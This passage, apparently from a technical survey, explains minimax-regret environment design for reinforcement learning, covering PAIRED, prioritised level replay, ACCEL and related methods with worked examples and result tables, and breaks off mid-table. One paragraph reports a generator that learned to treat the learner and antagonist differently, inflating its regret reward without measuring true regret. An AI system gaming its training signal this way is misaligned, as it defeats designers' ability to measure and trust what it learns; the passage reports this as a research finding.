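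In the game with two doors, suppose each player responds only to the other's latest move. The robot opens the left door, so the generator switches to θ₂. The robot then switches to the right door, the generator returns to θ₁, the robot goes back to the left door, and the cycle repeats forever. Averaging over the cycle does not help, because a robot that opens each door half the time has a regret of 0.5 on θ₁, which is no better than always opening the left door.

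Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, found the same cycle in a problem about forming beliefs. A person sees one signal about which of two equally likely states is true. The signal is correct with some unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. Regret is the squared difference between the probability the person gives to the signalled state and the probability they would give if they knew the signal's reliability. If nature makes the signal perfect, the person should state 1. Nature then does best to make the signal useless, so the person should state 1/2, and nature does best to make it perfect again. At equilibrium, nature chooses each extreme half the time and the person states 3/4, for a regret of 1/16 in either case. The person does not need to randomise, because they can state an intermediate probability and squared error penalises large misses heavily. The robot does need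 to, because it has no option between the left and right doors.

Fictitious play stops the chase by having each player respond to the average of everything the other has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite zero-sum games, the payoffs guaranteed by the two players' average strategies converge to the value of the game. Guggenberger and Huang used this method to compute minimax regret rules. Each round of their algorithm also gives two bounds on V. The worst-case regret of the learner's average policy is an upper bound, and the expected regret of the best reply to the generator's average distribution is a lower bound.

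For the two doors, starting with the left one, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Robot's probability of A | Generator's reply | Upper bound on V | Generator's average probability of θ₁ | Lower bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | θ₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | θ₁ | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2/3 | θ₂ (tied) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The bounds meet in the third round, which proves that V is 1/3. Finishing this quickly depends on how the tie is broken. In general, the worst-case regret can rise from one round to the next, and Guggenberger and Huang recommend keeping the best rule found so far.

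Their largest test had 300 observations on each of two treatments, which allows about 10¹³⁶³⁷ non-random rules even after symmetry has removed many. After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the worst-case regret agreed with the known minimax value, 0.00694, to five decimal places. The method works with so many rules because Bayes' theorem gives the policymaker's best reply directly, without comparing rules one by one. Finding nature's best reply took the most computation, because it required a search over the grid, and the computation needed for that search grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. The same difficulty is much greater for a maze generator that places 50 walls.

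Other averaging methods have a known convergence rate. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the average strategy in counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information, approaches equilibrium with an error that shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In the version that uses neural networks, the error bound stops shrinking at a level that depends on the network's approximation error.

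These results concern the average strategy, which a designer who saves only the final network does not have. To play it, the designer would have to store earlier policies and draw one at random for each episode. Averaging the networks' weights would generally produce a policy that behaves like none of them.

### The worst-case prior

A Bayesian who does not know which level will arise assigns the levels a prior probability distribution and chooses the policy with the highest expected return. The generator's distribution Λ\* is also a prior, and the equilibrium policy is Bayes-optimal against it. Under a fixed distribution, the average of the best achievable returns does not depend on the policy, so the policy with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected return. The learner can therefore train with ordinary reinforcement learning on the levels it receives, and only the generator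 needs an estimate of regret.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour to train language models with up to 30 billion parameters. A single model writes training environments as programs and also learns to solve them. It is rewarded for completing the task when it acts as solver, and its reward as designer is an estimate of the solver's regret. The largest model beat the strongest alternative trained on fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks. Because both roles share the same weights, neither can change its strategy alone, so the definition of an equilibrium does not directly describe where this training would settle.

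Λ\* is the prior under which the best policy's expected regret is highest. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, proposed using such worst-case priors in reinforcement learning when a Bayesian has no good reason to choose a particular prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues later developed the theory and warned that a policy can be Bayes-optimal against the worst-case prior without being a minimax regret policy. In the two-door example, when θ₁ has probability 1/3, opening either door has an expected return of 1/3, and so does every mixture of the two. All of these policies are Bayes-optimal, but their worst-case regrets range from 1/3 to 1. A designer who freezes the generator's final distribution and trains a new learner on it could therefore end up with the policy with the highest worst-case regret.

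The worst-case prior depends on what the learner can find out. For slot machines with unknown success rates, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that it treats all machines alike, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart at the start. With two machines and a discount factor of 0.9, it was close to uniform, with slightly more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. In the problem that Che and colleagues studied, nature weakens the signal as the sample grows. With n observations, it mixes a useless signal with one whose advantage over chance shrinks like 1/√n, so the worst-case regret stays above zero however large the sample is. The same is true if the level space contains levels that differ by ever smaller amounts.

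Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared minimax policies with policies optimal for a uniform prior. On sets of 16 small random tasks, each five steps long, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret. On an infinite set of tasks with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, they could only approximate the solution, but the approximate minimax policy was the most robust across six test priors taken together. They left open whether the game has a value when the generator must choose from a continuous family of priors of a particular shape, as it did in the second experiment.

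### Partners in place of levels

The unknown part of a task may be another agent. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained policies to cooperate with new partners. A level in their setting is a team of some number of copies of the learner and partners from a fixed population. The generator chooses a distribution over teams.

The proof that this game has a value works when the team contains one copy of the learner. It assumes that the return is linear in the learner's mixture, which is no longer true when several copies randomise independently. For example, suppose two copies see the same thing and must open different doors. Under any deterministic policy they open the same door and fail, but if each tosses a coin to choose a door, they succeed half the time. The proof would cover such teams if all copies shared one random draw.

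Villin and colleagues' results matched the theory in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate everything exactly. Against the nine training partners, the policy trained for minimax regret had a worst-case regret of 3.79, compared with 4.97 for the policy trained on a uniform distribution and 9.00 for the one trained for maximin. The maximin generator had concentrated on a partner who always defects, so the learner never learned how to play with one who cooperates.

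A second experiment used a two-player cooking game in which each delivered soup earns 20 points. Every policy was a neural network. The table gives worst-case regret, averaged over three training runs. Melting Pot is a public benchmark that comes with its own partners.

| Training objective | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 230.7 | 248.2 | 187.1 |
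| Maximin return | 266.0 | 266.4 | 118.0 |
| Average over uniform teams | 357.6 | 327.1 | 228.1 |

Both adversarial objectives beat uniform training. On the Melting Pot partners, training for maximin return gave much lower regret than training for regret itself, and in the other two columns the difference between them is within the noise. The experiment favours maximin in two ways. No partner could make success impossible, so maximin's usual failure did not arise, and the regret objective relied on a separately trained network to estimate the best achievable score with each team.

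Villin and colleagues also bounded how much worst-case regret can grow with partners outside the training population. If every new partner's action probabilities are within a distance d of some training partner's, the increase is less than d·T²·r, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward per step. In their prisoner's dilemma test, d was 0.5, T was 3 and r was 5, so the bound was 22.5, which is more than the 15 a player could earn in the whole game. The actual increase was 0.56.

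### Approximate equilibria

Training stops before either player has an exact best response. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows how much this costs. Suppose the learner could lower its expected regret on Λ by at most ε by switching policy, and the generator could raise it by at most δ by switching distribution. Then

$$\max_{\theta}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \;\le\; G(\pi,\Lambda)+\delta \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}G(\pi',\Lambda)+\varepsilon+\delta \;\le\; V+\varepsilon+\delta$$

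The first two steps restate the definitions of δ and ε. The third holds because a minimax regret policy has an expected regret of at most V under any distribution, so the minimum expected regret under Λ is also at most V. The paper proves the result for finite environments in which the policy can see the level, but these steps do not depend on either assumption.

For example, suppose the robot opens the left door with probability 0.6 and the generator chooses θ₁ with probability 0.4. The expected regret is 0.34. The robot could lower it to 0.30 by always opening the left door, so ε is 0.04. The generator could raise it to 0.40 by always choosing θ₁, so δ is 0.06. The bound on worst-case regret is therefore V + 0.10, or about 0.43. The actual worst-case regret is 0.40.

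δ is harder to measure than ε. A designer can estimate ε by fixing the level distribution and training the learner further to see whether it improves. Estimating δ requires finding the worst level in Θ, which the generator may already be failing to do. If the generator proposes only θ₁ and the robot always opens the left door, regret during training and ε are both zero, but δ is 0.5, which the designer can't detect from the training data.

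The paper also considers a game in which the learner commits first and the generator replies with a distribution whose expected regret is within η of the worst. If the learner's regret under these replies is within ε of the lowest it could achieve, its worst-case regret is at most V + ε + η. This version doesn't require an equilibrium, but the learner must take into account how the generator's reply changes with the policy, whereas ordinary training treats the current levels as fixed.

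### The minimax gap

When no equilibrium exists, the order of moves matters. The difference it makes is the minimax gap:

$$\Delta \;=\; \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi,\Lambda)\;-\;\max_{\Lambda}\min_{\pi}G(\pi,\Lambda)$$

Suppose the robot at the two doors cannot randomise. If it moves first, it opens the left door and has a regret of 0.5. If the generator moves first, the most regret it can secure is still 1/3, which it does by choosing θ₁ a third of the time. The gap between the two values is 1/6. Neural networks can create a similar gap, because a network of fixed size may not be able to represent every mixture of the policies it can represent.

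The gap limits how close training can get to equilibrium, because ε + δ is at least Δ for every pair of strategies. It also tightens the bound on worst-case regret to V + ε + δ − Δ, where V is now the smallest worst-case regret among the available policies. If the robot always opens the left door and the generator chooses θ₁ a third of the time, ε is 0 and δ is 1/6. In this case ε + δ equals Δ, so the tighter bound is exactly V, or 0.5, even though the generator could still gain by switching.

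Randomising does not always close the gap if there are infinitely many levels. Suppose a robot must decide how many steps' worth of battery to charge before entering a corridor whose length can be any whole number, and it earns 1 if it reaches the end. However it randomises, some corridor is long enough to make it fail almost every time, so its worst-case regret is 1. But if the generator moves first and commits to a distribution of lengths, a large enough charge almost always succeeds, so the generator cannot guarantee any regret above 0. The gap between the two orders of play is therefore 1, the largest possible. Capping the corridor's length removes the gap, since the robot can then charge for the longest corridor and have no regret.

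Even in a finite game with randomisation, the choice of benchmark can make the regret depend on who moves first. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered comparing the learner with the best policy for someone who knows the level distribution but not the level. This benchmark seems fairer because nobody can open the right door every time without knowing the level. If the generator moves first, the learner can always match this benchmark and has zero regret. If the learner moves first, the generator can choose a single level, where this benchmark equals the original one, so the worst-case regret at the doors is still 1/3. The game has no equilibrium because regret measured this way is no longer linear in the generator's probabilities.

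## Training the generator against a second learner: PAIRED

To maximise true regret, a generator needs the best achievable return on every level it might build, which a designer can rarely supply. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues instead use the score of a second learner, the antagonist. The antagonist has the same kind of network and the same observations as the learner, but it shares a reward with the generator, so the two form a team against the learner.

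### One round of training

In the maze experiments, a round of PAIRED goes as follows:

1. The generator builds a level in 52 moves. The first places the starting point, the second places the goal and the other 50 place walls. At each move the generator sees the whole map so far, the number of the move and a list of 50 random numbers, which allows it to build a different maze each time.
2. The learner and the antagonist each play several episodes on this level.
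3. The program estimates regret from the returns of these episodes.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

The estimate compares the antagonist's best episode with the learner's average. If each plays M episodes, with returns R^A for the antagonist and R^P for the learner, it is

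$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}} \;=\; \max_{i} R^A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R^P_j$$

Suppose the learner and the antagonist each play four episodes in the labyrinth from the earlier example, where the shortest route takes 60 steps and the limit is 250. The learner reaches the goal once, in 100 steps, so its average return is 0.16. The antagonist reaches it twice, in 80 and 120 steps, for returns of 0.712 and 0.568. Subtracting the learner's average from the antagonist's best return gives an estimate of 0.712 − 0.16 = 0.552, fairly close to the true regret of 0.624. Comparing the two averages would give only 0.16. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best episode made the generator's reward less noisy, and more accurate for difficult but solvable levels.

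If a level is deterministic and some policy in Π can repeat the antagonist's best episode, that episode's return cannot exceed the best achievable return, so on average the estimate is at or below the true regret. Randomness in the level can make the estimate too high. Suppose the best available action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and both players take it in ten episodes each. The antagonist gets the reward at least once with probability 0.65. The expected estimate is then 0.55, so a generator could keep earning reward for such a level indefinitely, even though the learner already plays perfectly and its true regret is zero.

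### Why the generator starts with easy levels

Among levels that the learner fails completely, the regret estimate is largest where the antagonist scores highest, which is where the goal is close. With a 250-step limit, an antagonist that takes the shortest route gets 0.964 on a 10-step level and 0.784 on a 60-step one. If the learner gets 0 on both, the generator gets a higher reward for the 10-step level. Once the learner can solve that level in 12 steps, the regret there falls to about 0.007, and the generator has to find a harder level.

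The training levels therefore become more difficult as the learner improves, without a designer setting a schedule. This depends on faster solutions earning more reward. If every success earned a reward of 1 with no discounting, a short maze and a long one would give the generator the same reward, provided the antagonist solved both and the learner solved neither.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

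Theorem 2, the paper's main theoretical result, shows that the learner's policy is a minimax regret policy under two conditions. The learner, antagonist and generator must be in a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and generator must be *jointly* a best response to the learner, meaning that they could not increase the difference in returns even by changing both of their strategies at once. Together they therefore choose the level where the learner's regret is largest and the best policy for that level, so the difference in returns equals the learner's true worst-case regret. The two-player equilibrium argument then applies.

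If the three players randomise independently, the joint condition can hold in equilibrium only if the learner has no regret on any level. The learner could copy the antagonist and make the difference zero, so in equilibrium the difference cannot be positive. But a joint best response makes the difference at least as large as the learner's worst-case regret, so that regret must be zero.

The two-door game, whose minimax regret is 1/3, illustrates a gap between PAIRED's proof and its algorithm. The antagonist would have to always open the door with the reward, but like the learner, it cannot see which door that is. The proof treats the antagonist and generator as a single player, which in effect lets the antagonist's policy depend on the generator's draw. In the algorithm, they are separate networks with no such link. Using the antagonist's best episode partly makes up for this, because an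 antagonist that picks a door at random in each of ten episodes will almost certainly open the correct one at least once.

Theorem 10, in the paper's appendix, drops the joint condition. In any Nash equilibrium of the three players, it gives

$$U_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; U_\theta(\pi_A) \quad \text{for every level } \theta$$

where π is the learner's policy and π_A the antagonist's. The proof is short. Because the learner could copy the antagonist, the difference is at most zero on the levels in use, and if it were positive on any other level, the generator would switch to that one.

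Theorem 10 guarantees little unless the antagonist is good. Suppose the generator always builds a maze with a sealed goal, and the learner and antagonist stand still on every level. Neither gains by moving, because the goal is unreachable. The generator gains nothing by building a different maze, because both would stand still there too. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it satisfies Theorem 10 because both returns are zero on every level. Yet the learner's regret in a nearly empty room is 0.964. The joint condition of Theorem 2 rules this case out, because the generator and antagonist would gain 0.964 if the generator built that room and the antagonist walked to the goal.

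The sealed maze is only the most extreme example. If both learners use the same policy, that policy is optimal on at least one level, and the generator always chooses that level, then no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, a policy that only walks straight ahead is part of an equilibrium in which the generator always places the goal straight ahead.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues asked how often the antagonist and generator coordinate and what training conditions this requires. The algorithm updates each network against the current behaviour of the others and has no step that searches for joint changes. The antagonist and generator therefore find a joint improvement only when random exploration happens to produce a solvable level and a successful antagonist together.

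### The experiments of 2020

The mazes measured 15 by 15 tiles, including the outer wall. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, with an adversary that lowers the learner's return, and with a version of that adversary that used populations of learners and generators. They tracked the length of the shortest route in the mazes the learner solved. With PAIRED, this length kept growing during training, while with the other two adversaries it stayed roughly the same as with domain randomisation.

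They then tested the learners on mazes that a person had designed, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On rooms with an unusual number of scattered walls, most methods did well. The largest differences appeared on the two hardest layouts:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary that lowers return | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

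Each percentage comes from 50 trials, but trials with the same trained network are not independent. The 18% is nine successes, which could all have come from one of the five networks. Dennis and colleagues also used validation mazes, including another labyrinth and another maze, to choose their training settings, though they did the same for the competing methods.

Newer results suggest that the gap depends heavily on the implementation. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agents trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 38% to 51% of attempts on three labyrinths and averaged 76% over eight test mazes, and PAIRED performed about as well. The 2020 experiments showed that a generator could learn to build structured, solvable mazes from regret alone, but they are weaker evidence that a designer should prefer PAIRED to random levels.

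The second test used the simulated hopping robot. The return-lowering adversary had made this task impossible, but the PAIRED generator kept it feasible, and the resulting policy performed better on combinations of mass and friction that it had not been trained on.

In this experiment the generator saw only the number of the time step, and both learners received the same torques. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an attempt by the same researchers without these safeguards. In that attempt the generator changed the resistance of a robot's joints during the episode. It seemed to distinguish the learner from the antagonist, applying stronger forces to the learner and making the task easier for the antagonist. The difference in their returns grew, but it no longer measured regret, because the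 two were not playing the same level. The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished them. The two may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's current state revealed which of them was in control.

### Which parts of the method mattered

If the antagonist stops improving, the generator has no incentive to build harder levels. Dennis and colleagues therefore tried two versions without a fixed antagonist. One used a population of learners and measured regret as the best return in the population minus the average. The other, Flexible PAIRED, used the same measure with only two learners. On the hard test mazes, both did better than domain randomisation and the return-lowering adversary, but worse than the original PAIRED. In these versions the antagonist can be a different learner on each level, so the generator has no fixed learner to coordinate with.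 Dennis and colleagues took the result as a sign that this coordination matters.

In theory, it makes no difference whether the two learners train on regret or plain reward, since the policy with the highest return on a given set of levels also has the lowest regret. In the PAIRED experiments, however, plain reward produced more complex behaviour, probably because regret is noisier. When a learner trains on regret, its reward rises and falls with the other learner's luck, which it can neither observe nor influence.

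The regret version also only approximated regret. Subtracting the other learner's best return at the end of an episode would have punished a learner for reaching the goal, so the program spread the penalty over the steps. If the other learner's best return is 0.75 and the limit is 250 steps, each step subtracts 0.003 from the learner's return. A learner that finishes in 50 steps loses 0.15, while one that never finishes loses 0.75. However, the test results in the table above came from learners trained with this per-step penalty, because those settings had done best on the validation mazes. The paper therefore establishes an advantage for plain reward only in the complexity of the mazes that learners solved during training, not in performance on new mazes.

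The way the generator builds a level had a much larger effect. In an alternative design, the generator went through all 169 tiles in order and chose whether to place the start, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. This let it fill as many tiles as it liked, but the average route in solved mazes fell from about 15 steps to about 2. Dennis and colleagues suspected that an untrained generator of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes. Neither learner can then make progress, so their returns are equal and the generator gets no signal about what to change. This is close to the idle equilibrium described above. They recommend a design in which even random moves often produce a solvable level.

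### When the antagonist is no better than the learner

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the regret estimates must be systematically wrong, because there is little reason to expect the antagonist to outperform the protagonist. Both learn from the same levels, with the same algorithm, for the same length of time. If a level requires a skill that neither has, both fail and the estimated regret is zero, even if the true regret is large.

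*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* demonstrates this with mazes in which a locked door may block the way to the goal. In most random mazes, the learner can walk around the door and ignore the key. A PAIRED generator gets no reward for a maze that requires the key until the antagonist has learned to use it, and the antagonist has no chance to learn until the generator builds such mazes. PAIRED did extremely poorly on the test mazes, all of which required the key.

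Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that without coordination the learner only has to become as good as the antagonist. They trained programs to fill in forms and book flights on generated websites, which the generator assembled from 40 kinds of building block, such as menus and text boxes. They used the flexible estimate:

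$$\max(R^A, R^P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert R^A - R^P\rvert$$

As the right-hand side shows, the generator's reward is half the gap between the two learners' returns, whichever learner is ahead. Neither learner can limit the other's progress for long, because the generator concentrates on environments the weaker one cannot yet solve.

The flexible estimate is still zero when both learners fail, so Gur and colleagues added a budget term. It rewards the generator for making complex websites when the learners succeed and penalises it for doing so when they fail, which pushes it towards simpler websites when neither learner can cope. With the flexible estimate and the budget term, the learners clearly outperformed those trained with the original PAIRED and succeeded more than 80% of the time on some unseen tasks. But the flexible estimate had made results worse in the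 mazes of Dennis and colleagues. The domains differ in many ways, so the two results don't show which estimate is better in general.

Website generation is close to current work on language models that act as agents. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats PAIRED as a forerunner of methods that automatically construct training environments for such models, and notes that regret has the same purpose as newer scores for how much a model can learn from a task.

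Training a second learner also takes a lot of computation, because it has to play every level too. *PACE* (2026) describes replay methods as a response to this inefficiency. These methods store levels and score them using the learner's own episodes.

### When the generator cannot learn

Even a strong antagonist would not help if the generator failed to learn from the regret estimates. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why the generator's task is difficult. The generator receives a single reward after placing the last wall, with no indication of which walls mattered. The number of possible mazes is enormous. The reward for the same maze also changes as the two learners improve.

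Experiments with PAIRED showed two kinds of failure. In mazes, the generator settled too early on a small range of designs, and the mazes became emptier as training went on. In a car-racing simulator, where the generator sets 12 points that define a track, the early tracks were too hard for the learner and it never recovered. The generator then kept producing simple tracks that the antagonist could drive, because an easy track has high regret if the antagonist can drive it and the learner can't. After five million steps the learner still could not get round a plain circular track. Regret can therefore identify what the learner should practise without ensuring that it learns from the practice.

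Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards a network for keeping its choices varied. Behavioural cloning trains the learner to imitate the antagonist's actions, which makes sense when the antagonist has already solved the level. They trained learners on mazes with 25 walls and tested them on 12 others:

| Version | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 0.24 |
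| With cloning | 0.18 |
| With entropy bonus | 0.45 |
| With both | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR, a replay method | 0.64 |

Cloning helped only when combined with the entropy bonus, and the best version varied by task. In car racing, it was the one in which the two learners imitated each other, and it beat the replay method. With up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. This comparison ran the original PAIRED without an entropy bonus. Dennis and colleagues had used one for the generator in their own transfer tests in 2020, so part of the improvement comes from restoring that setting.

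Replacing the generator's learning algorithm helped less. Mediratta and colleagues kept the antagonist but made random edits to existing levels, using the difference in returns to decide which levels to keep. In mazes, this method did worse than a trained generator with an entropy bonus. For a simulated two-legged walker, it did better than PAIRED but worse than the same editing method with a score based on the learner alone.

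### Generators that receive their reward sooner

*CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) reduced the generator's task to a single move. It first trained a separate network on random levels, without simulated episodes, to compress each level into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the level from that list. Sorting the wall positions beforehand meant that the network did not have to learn that the same walls in a different order make the same maze. The generator then picks one list, the network turns it into a complete level, and the reward follows at once. Keeping the network fixed after its initial training worked better than continuing to train it on regret.

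In navigation tasks, the solve rate was 45% higher than with PAIRED, and the learner did better on 14 of 16 test layouts. On 20 tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits, the improvement over PAIRED was 10.6-fold, which is less impressive because PAIRED can fail badly in car racing. Learning what levels look like from random examples may also have a drawback, because long walls are so rare in random mazes that the network may never learn to draw one.

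Other work drops the antagonist but keeps a trained generator. *TRACED* cites a 2024 method by Chung and colleagues as part of the same line of research. The method steers a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, towards levels with high estimated regret, so the generator doesn't have to learn from rewards.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* presents DEGen, which builds the level while the learner explores it. The generator fills in tiles only when they come into view, and its reward depends on what the learner does before the next tiles appear. DEGen estimates regret from the learner's own predictions of its return, without an antagonist. In ordinary mazes it reached a mean solve rate of 0.96, compared with 0.34 for a generator that used the same regret estimate but built the whole maze in advance.

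The next table compares DEGen with the best method that replays or edits random levels. In Sokoban, the learner has to push boxes onto marked tiles.

| Training levels | DEGen | Best replay or editing method |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 13×13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mazes with keys, 13×13 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Mazes with keys, 17×17 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mazes with keys, 21×21 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Sokoban, 9×9 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

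The advantage is large only in the biggest mazes, where a random layout rarely forces the learner to use the key. Training with DEGen takes about four times as long as with replay, so it makes little sense for small levels. DEGen also needs a simulator in which the program can determine which parameters affect what the learner currently sees, which is simple on a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera.

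Building the level during the episode also changes the game. In the two-door example, the generator could wait until the robot opened a door and then always put the reward behind the other one. Randomising would no longer help the robot, and the best it could do is always open the left door, with a regret of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The equilibrium results assume that the generator chooses a level without seeing what the learner does on it, so they do not carry over to a generator that can respond to each move.

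## Finding high-regret levels by replay and editing

Replay methods don't need a trained generator, which is the hardest part of PAIRED to train. They draw levels at random, keep those with the highest estimated regret, and train the learner on them repeatedly. They can adapt quickly as the learner improves, because a new regret score immediately changes how likely a level is to be selected, whereas a trained generator has to update its network.

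### Prioritised level replay

When a program samples levels uniformly, many of them add little to learning, as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) notes. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed storing the useful ones. Each episode of prioritised level replay (PLR) goes as follows:

1. With probability p, the program draws a level from a buffer of at most K stored levels. Otherwise, it generates a new level at random.
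2. The learner plays the level and trains on the episode.
3. The program scores the level. The score stands in for regret, and in the original version it measured how wrong the learner's predictions of its own return were.
4. If the level came from the buffer, the new score replaces the old one. If the level is new and the buffer is full, the program finds the stored level with the lowest chance of replay and replaces it if the new level scores higher.

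The chance of replay has two parts:

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

P_S favours levels with high scores, and P_C favours levels that the learner has not played for a long time. P_C is needed because scores go out of date as the learner changes. P_S commonly gives the level ranked r a weight of (1/r)^(1/β), which can make it very uneven. With a typical setting for mazes, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the top level receives about 87% of P_S, or 61% of all replays, until a new score moves it down.

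The first tests used Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. PLR alone matched the best previous result on unseen levels. Combined with the previous leading method, it raised test return by more than 76% over standard training.

### Why training on fewer levels restores the guarantee

PLR trains on levels from a buffer, which are meant to have high regret, and on new random levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) models this as a game between the learner and two sources of levels. A curator that maximises regret supplies a share p of the training episodes, and a random generator supplies the rest. If all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then in any Nash equilibrium the learner's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the minimax value V. The paper prints this inequality in the wrong direction, which would make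 it true of any policy, but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.

With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, this bound allows an excess of 1, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter bound follows from comparing the learner's policy π with a minimax regret policy. Let M be the worst-case regret of π. In equilibrium, π has the lowest possible expected regret on the mixture of levels. That regret is at most V, because a minimax regret policy has at most V on every level. The curator's levels alone contribute pM, so

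$$p\,M \;\le\; p\,M + (1-p)\,G(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{random}}) \;\le\; V$$

and M is at most V/p. If half the episodes are replays, worst-case regret is at most 2V. If V is zero, M is zero too, so random levels do no harm in equilibrium when a single policy can be optimal everywhere.

They can do harm when levels favour different policies. The following example, adapted from the paper, has two unusual levels and a thousand ordinary ones, and the learner cannot tell them apart.

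| Policy | Unusual level 1 | Unusual level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret policy plays A and B half the time each, and its worst-case regret is 0.5. Suppose the curator chooses between the two unusual levels at random and supplies half the training episodes. A and B then each earn about 0.25 on average and C and D each earn 0.3, so the learner mixes C and D and has a regret of 0.7 on each unusual level. If the learner trained only on the curator's levels, A and B would each earn 0.5 and C and D only 0.3, so it would return to the minimax regret policy.

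Robust PLR trains the learner only on replayed levels. The learner still plays each new random level, but only so that the program can score the level. In effect p becomes 1, and the equilibrium policy is a minimax regret policy. The drawback in the example is that the learner earns nothing on the thousand ordinary levels, where C and D would have earned 0.3.

As with PAIRED, the guarantee holds only at an equilibrium. It also requires a curator that has access to the true regret and can choose any level in Θ. In practice, the program has only a proxy for regret, and in the maze experiments it replayed levels from a buffer of 4,000. A level that the random generator never produces cannot enter the buffer, so even an exact equilibrium on the stored levels would guarantee nothing about it. The program also replays some levels only because they are old, which a regret-maximising curator would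 not do.

### Editing levels that already work

PLR finds new levels by random sampling, so it cannot build on the ones it has already found. If a maze with half a long wall has high regret, PLR can replay that maze, but a maze with the whole wall has to come up by chance. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds an editing step. ACCEL trains the learner on a replayed level and then makes a few random changes to a copy. The learner plays the edited copy without training on it, and the copy enters the buffer if its score is high enough. In mazes, each copy receives five edits, each of which adds or removes a wall or moves the goal.

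A five-by-five room shows how edits can build on each other. S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
Level 0    Level 1    Level 2    Level 3    Level 4
.....      .....      .....      ..#..      ..#..
.....      .....      ..#..      ..#..      ..#..
S...G      S.#.G      S.#.G      S.#.G      S.#.G
.....      .....      ..#..      ..#..      ..#..
.....      .....      .....      .....      ..#..
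```

Suppose the learner moves one tile per step and earns 1 − 0.9·(M/50) for reaching the goal at step M. It has already learned to cross the empty room. Each time a level enters the buffer, the learner trains until it can solve that level.

| Level | Shortest route | What the learner does at first | Regret | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 steps | walks straight into the wall | 0.892 | yes |
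| 2 | 8 steps | goes up one tile and gets stuck | 0.856 | yes |
| 3 | 8 steps | follows the wall to the top and gets stuck | 0.856 | yes |
| 4 | none | cannot succeed | 0 | no |

By the end, the learner has to turn back and try the other end of the wall. A generator that places four walls at random on the 23 free tiles has a 1 in 8,855 chance of producing level 3. With edits that add one wall, then two, then one, it takes an average of 23 + 231 + 20 = 274 attempts to produce it.

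The saving depends on levels 1 and 2 having high regret when they appear. ACCEL relies on the assumption that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. Level 4 is an exception, since one extra wall lowers regret from 0.856 to 0, but this does little harm because the program discards the level. It would be worse if the learner failed only when all four walls were present, because levels 1 and 2 would then have no regret and editing would have no high-regret level to start from.

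Because ACCEL trains only on replayed levels, it has the same equilibrium guarantee as robust PLR, with the same assumptions.

### Results on mazes, racing tracks and rough terrain

The table combines the main comparisons from 2021 and 2022. Maze results are out of 1, and the others are average returns. The two maze columns are not comparable because they use different training and test mazes.

| Method | Mazes, 2021 | Car racing, 2021 | Mazes, 2022 | Walking, 2022 |
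|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 | 0.39 | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 | 0.62 | 61 |
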